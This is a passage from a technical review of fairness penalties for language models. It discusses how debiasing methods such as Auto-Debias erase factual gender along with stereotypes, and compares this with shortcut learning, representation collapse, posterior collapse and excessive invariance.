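A matching penalty is not neutral in this dispute, because it trains the model to treat every pair it covers equally. The list of terms also contains assumptions. Wang (2025) argues in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that fairness research has wrongly treated racism, sexism, ableism and ageism as if one method suited them all. The toxicity experiment is an example, since its training could swap any identity term for any other, which treated "gay" and "Muslim" as equivalent. Labelling pairs one by one avoids some of these assumptions, but someone still has to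 decide which differences matter. Demir and colleagues had a language model assign the labels under a policy they developed with domain experts, so the judgements are in that policy. They plan to publish their prompt pairs but not the rubrics they used to score the answers, because they don't want to present their own judgements as the correct ones.

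## Factual gender and gender stereotype

When two inputs differ in gender, the text often shows whether their outputs should differ too. A model that continues "The sister said that" should give "she" a higher probability than "he", because a sister is female by definition. Many models also give "she" a higher probability after "The nurse said that", although nothing in the sentence indicates the nurse's gender. The first prediction is based on factual gender, which is stated in the text or is part of a word's meaning, while the second is based on a stereotype about nurses.

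A model that couldn't use factual gender would lose track of which person a text refers to. In a story about a brother and a sister, the pronouns often show which of them is speaking. The model would have more trouble with translation, because many languages mark gender more than English does. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) points out that Czech and German mark it on many more words. In Czech, for example, the verb in "the sister said" has to be feminine.

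Most nurses are women, so guessing "she" for a nurse is often right and lowers the loss on ordinary text. But a model that always writes "she" is wrong about every male nurse. The model can avoid guessing by writing "they" or repeating "the nurse", as a careful writer would.

Changing "sister" to "brother" moves a language model's probability from "she" to "he", and so does changing "nurse" to "pilot". The first shift is correct because the words state a person's gender, which makes the pair an asymmetric counterfactual. The second shift reflects a stereotype and should not happen. A fairness penalty that omits the first pair may still weaken the correct shift if the network represents factual and stereotyped gender with the same internal numbers.

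### Testing both kinds of gender

*DIFAIR* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) tests masked language models on both factual gender and gender stereotype. These models learn to fill in a blank from the words on both sides of it. The test has 2,506 sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, each with one gendered word blanked out. In 984 of them, the rest of the sentence reveals the gender, as in "The lady made ___ Spurs debut in the North London derby". The other 1,522 are neutral, such as "___ died praying to god to forgive the assailants".

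For each sentence, the researchers take the model's most probable masculine word and its most probable feminine word. The gap is the absolute difference between their probabilities.

specific score = average gap on the gender-specific sentences

neutral score = 1 − average gap on the neutral sentences

combined score = 2 × specific × neutral / (specific + neutral)

Suppose a model gives "her" a probability of 0.80 and "his" 0.05 in a specific sentence, and "he" 0.50 and "she" 0.20 in a neutral one. Its specific score is then 0.75 and its neutral score is 0.70. The combined score is 0.72, the harmonic mean of the two, and it is low whenever either score is low.

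Suppose a model has no gender signal at all and always gives "he" and "she" a probability of 0.30 each. Its neutral score is a perfect 1, so someone who tested it only on neutral sentences would conclude that it was completely fair. But its specific score is 0, because it gives both pronouns the same probability even when the sentence is about the lady, and so its combined score is also 0.

This happens in practice with DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's 2018 model BERT that was not made to improve fairness. On a scale of 0 to 100, DistilBERT has a higher neutral score than BERT (93.3 against 63.7) but a lower specific score (29.7 against 58.0). Part of the reason is that DistilBERT is worse at filling in blanks. In the specific sentences, its first choice is a gendered word of either kind 58% of the time, compared with 80% for BERT. When both gendered words have low probabilities, the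 gap between them is small, which raises the neutral score.

The specific score is also flawed because it measures how strongly a model favors one gender, and only indirectly whether that gender is correct. A model that confidently wrote "his" for the lady would score as well as one that wrote "her", since the gap is the same size in either direction. About a third of the specific sentences rely on a first name, such as Penelope, which is weaker evidence of gender than a word like "lady". Still, a person who did the task had a combined score of 93.9, while the best of the twelve models, XLNet-large, had 70.0.

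### Auto-Debias and its rivals

Zakizadeh and colleagues also tested models that other methods had made fairer. The method introduced in *Auto-Debias* (Guo, Yang and Abbasi, 2022) is the closest of these to a matching penalty, and it works in two steps.

The first step is to search for prompts on which the model treats men and women most differently. The program builds prompts of up to five words from the 5,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia and keeps the best 100 at each length. One result is "professional domestic real". The model fills the blank in "he professional domestic real ___" and then in "she professional domestic real ___". The prompts are ungrammatical, but they bring out large differences.

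The second step trains the model to remove those differences. For each prompt, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions for "he" and for "she", over a list of stereotype words such as "manager" and "receptionist". Other pairs, such as "man" and "woman", contribute in the same way. The objective includes no task loss, so it doesn't reward keeping a useful difference. Short training limits the change, with one pass over the 500 prompts at a low learning rate.

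The table shows how this method and four others changed BERT-base, the smaller of the two main BERT models. The last column gives the percentage of specific sentences where the model's first choice was a gendered word, whether or not it was correct.

| Method | Specific score | Neutral score | Combined score | Gendered first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 63.9 | 60.8 | 80.0 |
| Orthogonal projection | 59.5 | 60.5 | 60.0 | 76.5 |
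| Dropout | 55.2 | 68.6 | 61.2 | 74.9 |
| Augmentation with adapters | 34.3 | 80.2 | 48.1 | 76.5 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 34.1 | 86.4 | 48.9 | 71.1 |
| Auto-Debias | 13.9 | 91.8 | 24.2 | 63.0 |

Auto-Debias had the best neutral score and by far the worst specific score. Zakizadeh and colleagues attribute the low specific scores of debiased models to a lack of confidence about gender, not to a poorer choice of words. This is only partly true for Auto-Debias, because its model also chose gendered words less often. But that can't explain most of the loss, since the specific score would be about 46 if it had fallen only in proportion to the last column.

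The specific score fell for every kind of clue: from 53.8 to 8.2 with a gendered noun such as "lady", from 62.7 to 17.0 with another pronoun in the sentence, and from 54.0 to 9.7 with a biological fact such as giving birth. The training swapped nouns and pronouns but not biological facts, so learning to ignore the swapped words does not explain the whole drop. It may be because BERT uses the same stored vector to read a word and to predict it. If training makes "he" and "she" more alike as inputs, they also become harder to tell apart as outputs, whatever the clue. The toxicity classifier of Garg and colleagues showed a similar effect when its identity terms became nearly interchangeable.

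Guo and colleagues report that more training steps, more prompts and more target words make the model fairer but harm its language ability. They advise choosing the word lists carefully so as not to break "desirable connections". They tested BERT on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and none of its scores changed by more than 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1, but those tasks seldom depend on factual gender.

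Evaluations of newer methods have the same gap. Lan and colleagues used a similar penalty to bring BERT's gender score on a stereotype test from 58.01 to the ideal 50. They also show that another model's choice between "he" and "she" became more even for both a nurse and a doctor. They didn't run this test on a word like "sister", so their results don't show whether the models kept factual gender information.

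### What the contrast shows

Orthogonal projection, which Kaneko and Bollegala proposed in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* (2021), looks like the opposite of Auto-Debias because it left factual gender intact. Their training pushes the hidden representations of words that should be neutral, such as "doctor" and "nurse", to be at right angles to gender. It does not target words like "sister", whose gender is factual. A second term preserves the information in the original model.

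However, the method did not make BERT fairer on this test, since the neutral score fell slightly. A method that changes little will preserve factual gender. But the low neutral score doesn't prove that the method failed at its own task, because many of the neutral sentences name no occupation. The bias in those sentences is a general preference for one gender, which a method aimed at words like "nurse" may not affect.

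With counterfactual augmentation, the specific score fell from 58.0 to 34.1, which is more surprising. This method adds gender-swapped copies of sentences, so "the lady made her debut" also appears as "the gentleman made his debut". Because the noun and pronoun change together, the copies should teach the model that the two agree.

The scores for individual clues suggest part of the answer. Augmentation preserved about four fifths of the original score when another pronoun gave the gender, but a little under three fifths when a name or biological fact did. If the swapping leaves names and biological facts unchanged, it produces sentences in which Penelope is "he" or a man gives birth, which teach the model that these clues are unreliable. This does not explain why the score for gendered nouns also fell by half, unless the swap list missed many of those nouns.

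In the table, the methods' ranking by neutral score is exactly the reverse of their ranking by specific score, as one would expect if they all mainly turned down a single gender signal by different amounts. The last gains on the neutral sentences also came with the steepest losses on the specific ones. Auto-Debias beat counterfactual augmentation by 5 points on the neutral sentences but was 20 points worse on the specific ones.

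But the ratio of gain to loss varies. In RoBERTa-base, a model similar to BERT, orthogonal projection raised the neutral score by 6.9 points and lowered the specific score by only 4.5. Dropout, which randomly switches off more of the network during training, raised the neutral score by 5.5 points and lowered the specific score by 0.7. So factual gender and gender stereotype are at least partly separable. All of these models are small and old by today's standards, and none generates text from left to right as a chat model does.

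### Shared circuits in Llama and Olmo

More recently, in *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) looked inside two models that do generate text from left to right, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. Their benchmark pairs factual prompts such as "The sister is nice, isn't", where the next word should be "she", with stereotype prompts such as "The nurse is nice, isn't".

The researchers first searched for circuits, which are small parts of a network that can do a task almost by themselves. To find one, they ranked the connections between the network's components by their estimated effect on the answer and kept only the highest-ranked. They replaced what flowed through the other connections with values from a prompt about the other gender. They looked for the smallest circuit that still recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

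The circuits for factual gender and gender stereotype overlapped heavily, and each recovered much of the performance on the other's task. In Llama, the circuit for prompts such as "The nurse identifies as" recovered the full performance on prompts such as "She identifies as". Some overlap is unavoidable because both tasks end with the model producing a gendered word. Llama's circuits for naming a gender also recovered an average of 73% of the performance on a different task, choosing a pronoun. The overlap alone is therefore weak evidence that the model represents factual and stereotypical gender together.

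Removing neurons gives stronger evidence. Veloso and Schütze identified the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers and set their activity to zero. They then compared the probabilities of the expected word, its counterpart for the other gender and a neutral word such as "they". The table gives Llama's average probabilities, in per cent, before and after they removed 50 neurons.

| Prompts | Expected word | Other gender | Neutral word |
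|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | 67.7 → 47.0 | 28.9 → 23.8 | 3.4 → 29.2 |
| Factual | 91.5 → 79.9 | 7.2 → 12.4 | 1.3 → 7.8 |

When only the two gendered words are counted, removing the neurons weakened the model's use of factual gender slightly more than the stereotype it was meant to weaken. The expected word's share of their total fell from 93% to 87% on factual prompts and from 70% to 66% on stereotype prompts. The stereotype seems to weaken more when the neutral word is included, because most of the change on stereotype prompts is a shift to that word.

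Two controls suggest that most of the neurons that matter for stereotypes also matter for facts. When the researchers removed 50 random neurons, no probability changed by more than 0.02 percentage points. When they removed 50 of the neurons found only with the stereotype prompts, the expected word's probability on those prompts rose from 67.7% to 68.0%.

How much information about factual gender a model loses depends on the procedure. When the researchers set the 50 neurons to their average activity instead of zero, the expected word's probability on factual prompts fell only to 88.2% in Llama. In Olmo, it fell from 90.1% to 57.5% on factual prompts and from 63.7% to 49.8% on stereotype prompts. Removing neurons can also damage grammar. After the researchers removed five neurons from Olmo, personal pronouns appeared less than half as often among its ten most likely next words on stereotype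 prompts, and verbs often replaced them.

These experiments use ablation, which switches off parts of a finished model. A matching penalty is a form of regularisation that changes the weights gradually during training, and it could in principle teach the network to separate factual gender from stereotype. The ablation results still suggest why a penalty might weaken both. If fact and stereotype share neurons, the most direct way to reduce the stereotype is to weaken the signal they share.

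Suppose a model prefers "she" over "he" with a logit of 3 after "sister" and 1 after "nurse", which gives "she" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.73. If training can only multiply both logits by the same factor, lowering the probability after "nurse" to 0.55 requires cutting both logits to a fifth, which also lowers the probability after "sister" to 0.65. If the model had separate signals for factual gender and stereotype, training could remove the logit after "nurse" and leave the one after "sister" at 3. A task loss on sentences about sisters would push training towards that solution, but Auto-Debias has no task loss.

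### Is the damage just forgetting?

A rival explanation is that any long fine-tuning makes a model forget, and that the loss has little to do with matching or gender. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for a version of this in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*. They fine-tuned BERT-base and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on three kinds of news text: one with its gendered words swapped, one with them unchanged, and one with no gendered words.

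Training BERT on the third kind of text brought its score on a stereotype test to the ideal 50, just as training on the swapped text did. More training on the third kind tended to push the model towards reversed stereotypes. Because this text had no gendered words to learn from, Liu and colleagues conclude that forgetting alone can make a model look fair.

They also measured general damage to BERT using perplexity and accuracy on a sentiment task. The swapped and unswapped texts did equal harm, so swapping caused no extra damage. The text without gendered words did more harm, and sentiment accuracy fell as perplexity rose. Liu and colleagues blame the damage on the large amount of fine-tuning data needed to reach a fair score.

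This is convincing for sentiment, but they did not measure factual gender. Judging whether a film review is positive rarely depends on knowing that a sister is female, so the two losses could have different causes. The Llama results are also less clear, with no significant differences between the three kinds of text.

Forgetting is a poor explanation for some of the losses on DiFair. Zakizadeh and colleagues trained their BERT-base models for dropout and counterfactual augmentation on the same tenth of Wikipedia, except that augmentation added copies with the gendered words swapped. Specific scores were 55.2 with dropout and 34.1 with augmentation, and the difference was almost the same for RoBERTa-base. If more training on that text were enough to erase factual gender, dropout would have erased it too. In BERT-large, dropout scored lower than augmentation (19.7 versus 44.3), but Google had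 released those models separately. Zakizadeh and colleagues attribute the low dropout score to randomness in training.

Auto-Debias fits the account even less well, because it uses no debiasing corpus and makes only one pass over 500 short prompts. Training on ungrammatical prompts without a task loss could still do general damage quickly, and the fall in gendered first choices from 80% to 63% suggests that it did some. The ablation experiments involve no training, so forgetting cannot explain why factual gender declined in them.

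Both processes probably contribute. General forgetting probably accounts for much of the loss on unrelated tasks, and the shared signal for much of the loss of factual gender. One could separate them by repeating the Auto-Debias training with pairs of words unrelated to gender, such as "table" and "chair", and then measuring the specific score. If it stayed near 58, that would mean matching the gendered words caused the loss of factual gender. None of these studies includes that control.

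The two explanations also imply different remedies. Liu and colleagues tried two general protections against forgetting. Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data made the forgetting worse. Penalizing departures from the original model's predictions made little difference on BERT and kept Llama from becoming fair. If a shared signal is the main problem, training has to protect factual gender specifically, as the method in *Dual Debiasing* is designed to do.

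## How the failure compares with shortcuts, collapse and over-regularisation

Several known failures, including forgetting, resemble a model ignoring a sensitive token. In each, training lowers the loss while the model stops using something it needs. Researchers have remedies for most of these failures, and those remedies may also work here if the resemblance is close enough.

### Shortcut learning

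*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In the paper's simplest example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns the positions and ignores the shapes. It does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the positions change.

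They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

A network trained to tell stars from moons can easily lower its loss by using their position, and a language model can easily lower a matching penalty by ignoring the occupation. The closest example that Geirhos and colleagues give is a network that can write plausible captions without using the image.

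The two failures differ in whether the ignored cue would improve predictions on the training data. In the star pictures, shape adds no information once the position is known, so ordinary training does not push the network to use it. The word "baker" does add information, 0.368 nats for the word "kitchen" in the earlier example, and the model would use it if the penalty did not outweigh the gain. The penalised model also errs by neglecting a useful cue, rather than by relying on an unreliable one as a network with a shortcut does.

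The failure is more like shortcut learning in long texts, where other clues, such as mentions of bread and ovens, make the word "baker" almost redundant, just as the stars' position makes their shape redundant. A short prompt removes those clues, much as moving the stars to new corners removes the clue of position.

Suppressing a word can also lead to a new shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues mention a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges.

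### Collapse in self-supervised learning

Many image models train without labels. A program takes two random crops of a photograph, alters their colours and trains an encoder, a network that turns images into vectors, to give both versions similar vectors. This objective closely resembles a matching penalty with no task loss. An encoder can satisfy it perfectly by giving every image the same vector, which researchers call collapse.

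Chen and He (2020) show in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* that collapse can happen quickly. Their method compares two versions of an image by cosine similarity, the same measure used in the penalty of Huang and colleagues. A simple classifier using the resulting vectors was right 67.7% of the time on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When Chen and He removed one operation, the stop-gradient, the loss soon reached its lowest possible value and accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing.

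Contrastive methods prevent collapse by training the model to push apart the vectors of different images, which are called negative pairs. A model that gives every image the same vector cannot separate them, so collapse no longer minimises the loss.

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, instead add a variance term, which penalises any entry of the vector that varies too little over a batch of images:

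v = average over entries of max(0, 1 − √(variance + ε))

Here ε is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The term is zero once an entry's standard deviation reaches about 1. Another term reduces the correlation between entries so that they don't all carry the same information.

The variance term needs a minimum weight to work. In *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, Dizayee (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 89.6% at the default weight of 1 and 76.6% at 0.01. At 0.003 the network collapsed, and collapsed networks scored between 16% and 23%. When Dizayee based the term on the variance instead of its square root, collapse began at a much higher weight, between 0.35 and 0.4.

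The reason is the same as for the absolute and squared penalties in the baker example. The variance version pushes less as the vectors get closer together, while the standard-deviation version keeps pushing almost as hard until the spread falls to about 0.01. This steady force preserves differences in VICReg but removes them in logit pairing.

In Chen and He's method, the stop-gradient holds one of the two vectors fixed during each update. It works only with a predictor, a small extra network that processes the other vector. Without the predictor, accuracy was again 0.1%, because the stop-gradient then halves the gradient without changing its direction, as it does for the baker and the accountant.

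### Why a task loss leaves a partial collapse

A task loss with fixed labels rules out complete collapse, in which every input gets the same representation. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) studied what happens when each label also has a vector that training can change. Complete collapse then becomes possible again. Partial collapse is also possible, in which two classes come to share a vector and the model can no longer tell them apart. A language model that merges "baker" with "accountant" but still distinguishes other words has partially collapsed.

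In their experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, accuracy on the training set rose quickly and then fell, although the loss kept decreasing. Their theory attributes the decline to a small share of examples that the network cannot classify consistently. As with perplexity, a falling loss did not mean that the model could still make the distinctions it had learned.

Training on a task preserves only the distinctions the task depends on. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used pictures of zero to eight objects and actions that add or remove one object. They trained a network with two losses, one for predicting the representation of the next picture and one for predicting a reward that depends on whether the count equals a chosen number. With the first loss alone, all pictures collapsed into one cluster. With the reward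 loss alone, the network separated them into roughly three groups. With both losses, it formed nine clusters, one for each count.

Yu and colleagues prove that if both losses reach zero, two pictures must have different representations if their rewards differ now or would differ after the same sequence of actions. In a language model with a matching penalty, the two losses cannot both reach zero because they conflict over the occupation. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the task loss will keep the representations of "baker" and "accountant" distinct.

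Success also means something different in self-supervised learning. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) treats two versions of an image as counterfactuals that share their content and may differ in style. It proves that, under certain assumptions, matching them while preventing collapse recovers the content and discards the style. In a counterfactual pair of prompts, the shared part is "My friend is a ___, and we", and only the occupation changes. A self-supervised method that worked as intended would therefore discard the occupation.

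The theorem assumes continuous underlying factors, so it doesn't apply directly to words. The reasoning still applies, because matching discards whatever differs within a pair, even when a constant output is prevented.

### Posterior collapse

A variational autoencoder is a generative model with a latent variable z, a short list of numbers meant to summarise a whole text or image. An encoder turns each text x into a distribution q(z|x) over possible summaries. A decoder then tries to reproduce the text from a summary drawn at random from that distribution. Training minimises

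loss = E[−ln p(x|z)] + β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the decoder's loss on the text. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a reference distribution p(z) that is the same for every text. The second term's weight, β, is 1 in the standard version.

The divergence is zero for every text only if the encoder always produces p(z), in which case z carries no information about the text. Posterior collapse is the name for this outcome. The two objectives correspond closely:

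| | Matching penalty | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss | Loss on the next token | Loss on reproducing the text |
| Penalty | Difference between the two members of a pair | Divergence of q(z\|x) from p(z) |
| Degenerate way to make the penalty zero | Ignore the sensitive token | Make z independent of the text |
| What the model can still use | The rest of the prompt | The words already written |

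Whether collapse lowers the loss depends on the decoder. Suppose half the texts are about baking and half about tax, and z records the topic of each text. Recording it adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of divergence. If the decoder does not receive the previous words as input, knowing the topic reduces the loss by 0.368 nats on every word like "kitchen", so two such words more than offset the added divergence.

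A decoder that reads the earlier words can infer the topic from the first few. If it predicts as well as possible, giving it the topic in advance saves at most 0.693 nats over the whole text, however long the text is. At β = 1, recording the topic therefore brings no net gain, and any inefficiency in the encoder makes it a net loss. When β is above 1, it is always a net loss.

This resembles the penalised model, which can predict from "bread" and "ovens" while making little use of "baker". But a collapsed autoencoder can still be an excellent model of text, since it has lost only a summary that its designer wanted to use, for instance to control the topic. A language model that ignores the occupation is ignoring part of the user's prompt, and it predicts worse wherever the occupation matters.

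The weights β and λ also differ. The divergence and the reconstruction loss are both measured in nats, so β = 1 is a natural threshold for an ideal decoder. λ has no such threshold because a cosine distance or a gap between logits is not measured in nats.

### Excessive invariance

Most research on adversarial examples concerns classifiers that change their answer when they should not. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the opposite error in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input altered so that a person would label it differently but the model's output stays the same. A toxicity classifier makes this error when it gives "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" the same score.

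Jacobsen and colleagues blame the ordinary classification loss, which does not train a network to use more evidence once a few features are enough. They added a single pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, and its position indicated the digit. A standard network made no errors in training but misclassified 73.8% of test pictures without the pixel. When a background texture indicated the digit instead, shuffling the textures raised the error rate to 87.8%.

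The remedy is to add a second classifier that learns to predict the digit from the part of the representation that the main classifier doesn't use. Training the network to prevent this forces information about the digit into the part that the main classifier uses. In a network built for this purpose, the error rate without the pixel fell from 57.1% to 34.7%.

These networks ignored the digit's shape because they had an easier cue, so the experiment is also a case of shortcut learning. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines a closer parallel, in which the designer deliberately trains for invariance. Defences against adversarial examples train a classifier to keep its answer whenever an image changes by less than a set amount, on the assumption that such small changes never alter the right answer.

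Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes that alter an image's correct label. They changed a few pixels in each of 100 handwritten digits and showed the results to people. For 55 of them, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit, and those successful edits changed about 26 pixels on average. On the images that people relabelled, an undefended network gave the new label 80% of the time. Five defended networks gave it between 27% and 58% of the time, although not all of them were built to resist this kind of change.

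The clearest result concerns a defence with a mathematical guarantee. Its designers had proved that, for 87% of the test images, the network would give the original, correct label as long as no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 images that a program altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 images that a researcher altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed an unchanged answer in cases where the answer should have changed, as does a matching penalty of zero on an asymmetric pair.

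The larger the changes a network was trained to resist, the less often it agreed with people. A network trained against changes of up to 0.2 did worse than an undefended one even on images altered by 0.3 or more. Garg and colleagues similarly found that training affected cases it did not target. In their toxicity classifier, a penalty on non-toxic comments also closed most of the gap on toxic ones.

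Tramèr and colleagues prove that choosing a better measure of distance does not easily avoid the problem. A measure that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Choosing the right token swaps is hard for the same reason, since the designer has to know which swaps change the correct answer.

A list of word swaps is finite, so people could check all 406 pairs of occupations in Huang and colleagues' study, whereas nobody can inspect every small change to an image. But it is easier to decide whether two images of digits deserve the same answer, because each digit has a single correct label. A single yes-or-no judgement is too coarse for the swap between baker and accountant.

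### Ordinary over-regularisation

Regularisation is anything added to training to keep a model from fitting its data too closely. The most common form is weight decay, which Yao and colleagues note is equivalent to adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If the penalty is too strong, all the weights shrink so much that the model predicts badly even on its training data.

In the baker example, weight decay and a squared matching penalty can have the same effect on how the model uses the occupation. The matching penalty adds 4λs² to the loss, where s is the model's single number, and weight decay of strength κ adds κs²/2, so the two are equal when κ = 8λ. With λ = 0.1 and κ = 0.8, both lower the probability of "kitchen" after "baker" from 0.9 to 0.594.

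The difference appears in predictions that have nothing to do with occupations. Suppose the model also has a weight for predicting "York" after "New", which happens 99% of the time. Weight decay of 0.8 lowers that probability to 0.62, while the matching penalty leaves it at 0.99. (A weight decay of 0.8 is far above normal practice. Chen and He used 0.0001.)

A matching penalty is therefore like weight decay on a single dependence. In a real network, the penalty can also affect other behaviour, because a word's influence passes through weights that serve other purposes too. Even so, loss on new text clearly reveals over-regularisation, because the model does worse on most tokens, but it doesn't clearly reveal that a model is ignoring one occupation word.

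### Neural collapse and fairness

"Collapse" can also refer to something that accompanies successful training. Neural collapse can appear late in the training of a classifier. The representations of all examples in a class converge on the class's mean, and the means of different classes spread out evenly. The vector that the network stores for each class lines up with that class's mean, and the network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest. Neural collapse removes differences within a class but makes differences between classes very clear, whereas a constant representation removes both.

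Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, looked for this pattern in BERT and three fairer versions. They treated each word the model can predict as a class and examined 425 gendered words. In all three fairer versions, the alignment between a word's stored vector and its mean representation was more uniform across these words. The measure (lower is more uniform) fell from 0.096 to 0.070 in one version, 0.063 to 0.056 in another and 0.062 to 0.056 in the third. Their other three measures of neural collapse didn't change consistently, so the link is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

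They then added this alignment to the training objective. In MABEL, one of the fairer versions, the stereotype score fell from 56.9 to 55.4 (50 is ideal). The language score, the share of cases in which the model prefers a relevant word to an unrelated one, fell slightly, from 84.8 to 83.6. In a separate experiment on BERT, the same objective separated words such as "himself" and "herself" more clearly. A model needs gender information from the context to choose correctly between these words, so neural collapse is compatible with keeping factual gender, which a model loses if training makes "he" and "she" interchangeable.

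The same comparison includes a result that looks more like the degenerate solution. FairFil, an earlier debiasing method, had a nearly ideal stereotype score of 50.9, but its language score was only 44.9, compared with 84.2 for the original BERT. Random guessing would give about 50 on both. It is unclear from these scores whether the model had stopped using gender in particular or had lost most of its ability to fill in blanks.

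### Which remedies transfer best

The remedies for excessive invariance transfer best because the cause is nearly the same, in that training requires equal answers for inputs that deserve different ones. Tramèr and colleagues got better agreement with people by also training on slightly rotated and shifted digits, changes that certainly preserve the label. Their networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended one. They also point to work by Kaushik and colleagues, who had people make minimal edits that change a text's meaning. Training on such edits with correct labels would directly reward a model for continuing to use a sensitive token.

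Shortcut research is useful here mainly for its tests. Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing on data that differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined intended solution and are difficult for current models. Short prompts in which the sensitive token is the only clue would meet the first two conditions, provided someone has decided what the right continuation should depend on. Adding such prompts to the training data would also increase the training loss from ignoring the token. But it would not separate legitimate associations from stereotypes, since short prompts can carry both.

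The usual remedies for posterior collapse apply only partly to fairness penalties. Designers raise β gradually, leave a small amount of divergence unpenalised, or hide some of the earlier words so that the decoder has to use z. A fairness penalty could likewise tolerate a small difference, or training could hide "bread" and "ovens" so that the model has to rely on "baker". These changes would preserve some information about the occupation, but that information might be the more cheerful tone of text about bakers.

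The standard remedy for over-regularisation is to lower the regularisation weight until the loss on new text stops improving. Lowering the fairness penalty's weight, λ, can also help when a model has learned to ignore sensitive words, but the designer has to decide how far to lower it by measuring relevance instead of the loss.

The remedies for self-supervised collapse transfer least well to this problem, even though the objective looks the most similar. A variance term applies across a whole batch, so a model can satisfy it by giving different contexts very different vectors while still giving "baker" and "accountant" the same vector. Negative pairs from unrelated prompts have the same weakness. Using "baker" and "accountant" as a negative pair would push apart the two vectors that the matching penalty pulls together, and would separate their tone as well as their subject matter.

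## Penalties that match less

A matching penalty compares everything in a vector or an output, so it can remove a baker's subject matter along with the cheerful tone. Designers have tried to avoid this by comparing only tone, comparing only certain pairs, protecting a signal they want to keep, or holding one member of the pair fixed.

### Matching only the tone

Huang and colleagues designed a second penalty to avoid the loss of context, with a small sentiment classifier between the language model and the penalty. After ordinary training, they used the Google tool to find strongly positive and negative sentences in the training text, and trained the classifier to distinguish the two using the language model's hidden representations. They then froze the classifier and continued training the language model. The penalty is the cosine distance between the vectors the classifier computes for the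 two members of a pair, so differences that the classifier discards do not add to the penalty.

Suppose the vector at the occupation has two entries, one for tone and one for subject, with values (0.2, 1) for the baker and (−0.2, −1) for the accountant. A penalty on the whole vector mostly acts on the subject entry, where the gap is five times as large. A penalty applied through a perfect sentiment classifier would depend only on the tone entry, so it would be zero once the tones matched.

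A real classifier may respond to more than tone. If baking turns up mostly in happy sentences, the classifier may learn to compute tone + 0.1 × subject, which gives 0.3 for the baker and −0.3 for the accountant. Equal tones would still leave a gap of 0.2. To close it, the model has to leave out the subject or make the accountant's text more cheerful than the baker's. A classifier can also miss a kind of tone, such as condescension, and then the penalty does nothing to reduce it.

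The classifier's accuracy of almost 99% doesn't rule out either problem, because Huang and colleagues measured it on sentences with strong sentiment. The penalty, however, applies at the occupation word, often before the text has expressed any sentiment.

The table gives the percentage of continuations that mention the name, country or occupation in the prompt.

| Attribute and training text | No penalty | Whole vector, λ = 100 | Tone only, λ = 100 | Tone only, λ = 1000 |
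|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, Wikipedia | 53.5 | 0.2 | 49.0 | 11.1 |
| Country, Wikipedia | 31.1 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Occupation, Wikipedia | 24.3 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Name, news | 28.0 | 11.4 | 24.8 | 13.5 |
| Country, news | 23.0 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Occupation, news | 9.9 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

For names on Wikipedia text, the narrower penalty kept nearly all the mentions at λ = 100, but most of them disappeared at λ = 1000. With a large weight, even a small leak in the classifier adds a lot to the training loss. For countries and occupations on Wikipedia text, the narrower penalty hardly helped.

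A poor classifier can't be the whole explanation, because the same classifier worked well for names. A text's tone may depend partly on its subject. A first name implies little about the subject, but a sheriff's work involves crime and a designer's usually doesn't. A model that has to write about sheriffs and designers in the same tone may have to stop writing about crime.

Comparing the two penalties at the same remaining bias is fairer than comparing them at the same λ. When Huang and colleagues compared their news models at similar levels of bias, the tone-only penalty kept more relevance. When people rated texts from the tone-only model at λ = 100, the gap between "designer" and "accountant" was 0.056, down from 0.333 and about what chance alone would produce with 50 texts per prompt. But this model mentioned the occupation less than half as often as the original did.

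A chatbot's advice to a man and to a woman should match in much more than tone. Demir and colleagues therefore compare the answers' overall quality, as scored by the reward model used in reinforcement learning. The penalty is ½(μ − μ′)², where μ and μ′ are the average scores under the two prompts, so the answers can use different words without penalty as long as the average scores match.

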